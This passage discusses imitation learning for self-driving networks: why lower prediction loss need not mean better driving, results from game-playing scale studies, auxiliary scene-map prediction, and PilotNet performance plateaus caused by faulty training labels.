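The relation between loss and score is compatible with the ChauffeurNet result, in which the planner with the lower prediction error drove worse. Tuyls and colleagues varied only the size of the network and the amount of data, while the ChauffeurNet planners had different training objectives. Prediction error may be a good guide to the effect of scale but a poor guide to the choice of label.

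Scale can't remove the uncertainty that comes from hidden causes or from having several reasonable actions to choose from. If two actions are equally likely given what the network observes, the average negative log-likelihood can't fall below $\log 2$, or about 0.69.

The game results are encouraging for action labels, but they don't show how well such labels would work in driving, because a game-playing program can supply billions of consistent examples and the clone is tested in the same game. The study also measured how well the networks played instead of probing them, so the larger networks may have learned better features or may have used similar features more effectively.

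In the video-game driving experiment, learning to predict maps of the scene helped about as much as using ten times as much steering data. Ordinary driving footage needs no annotation, so collecting ten times as much could be cheaper than labelling every pixel. But Codevilla and colleagues saw diminishing returns from extra footage, and the ratio may be different for larger networks and real cameras.

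As NVIDIA's team added training data, PilotNet's driving often improved up to a point and then stopped. The team could test whether the network was too small by trying a larger one, but the cause was often faulty training data, and performance rose again once the team corrected it. A plateau may therefore reflect inaccurate labels rather than the limit of what a network can learn from that kind of label.
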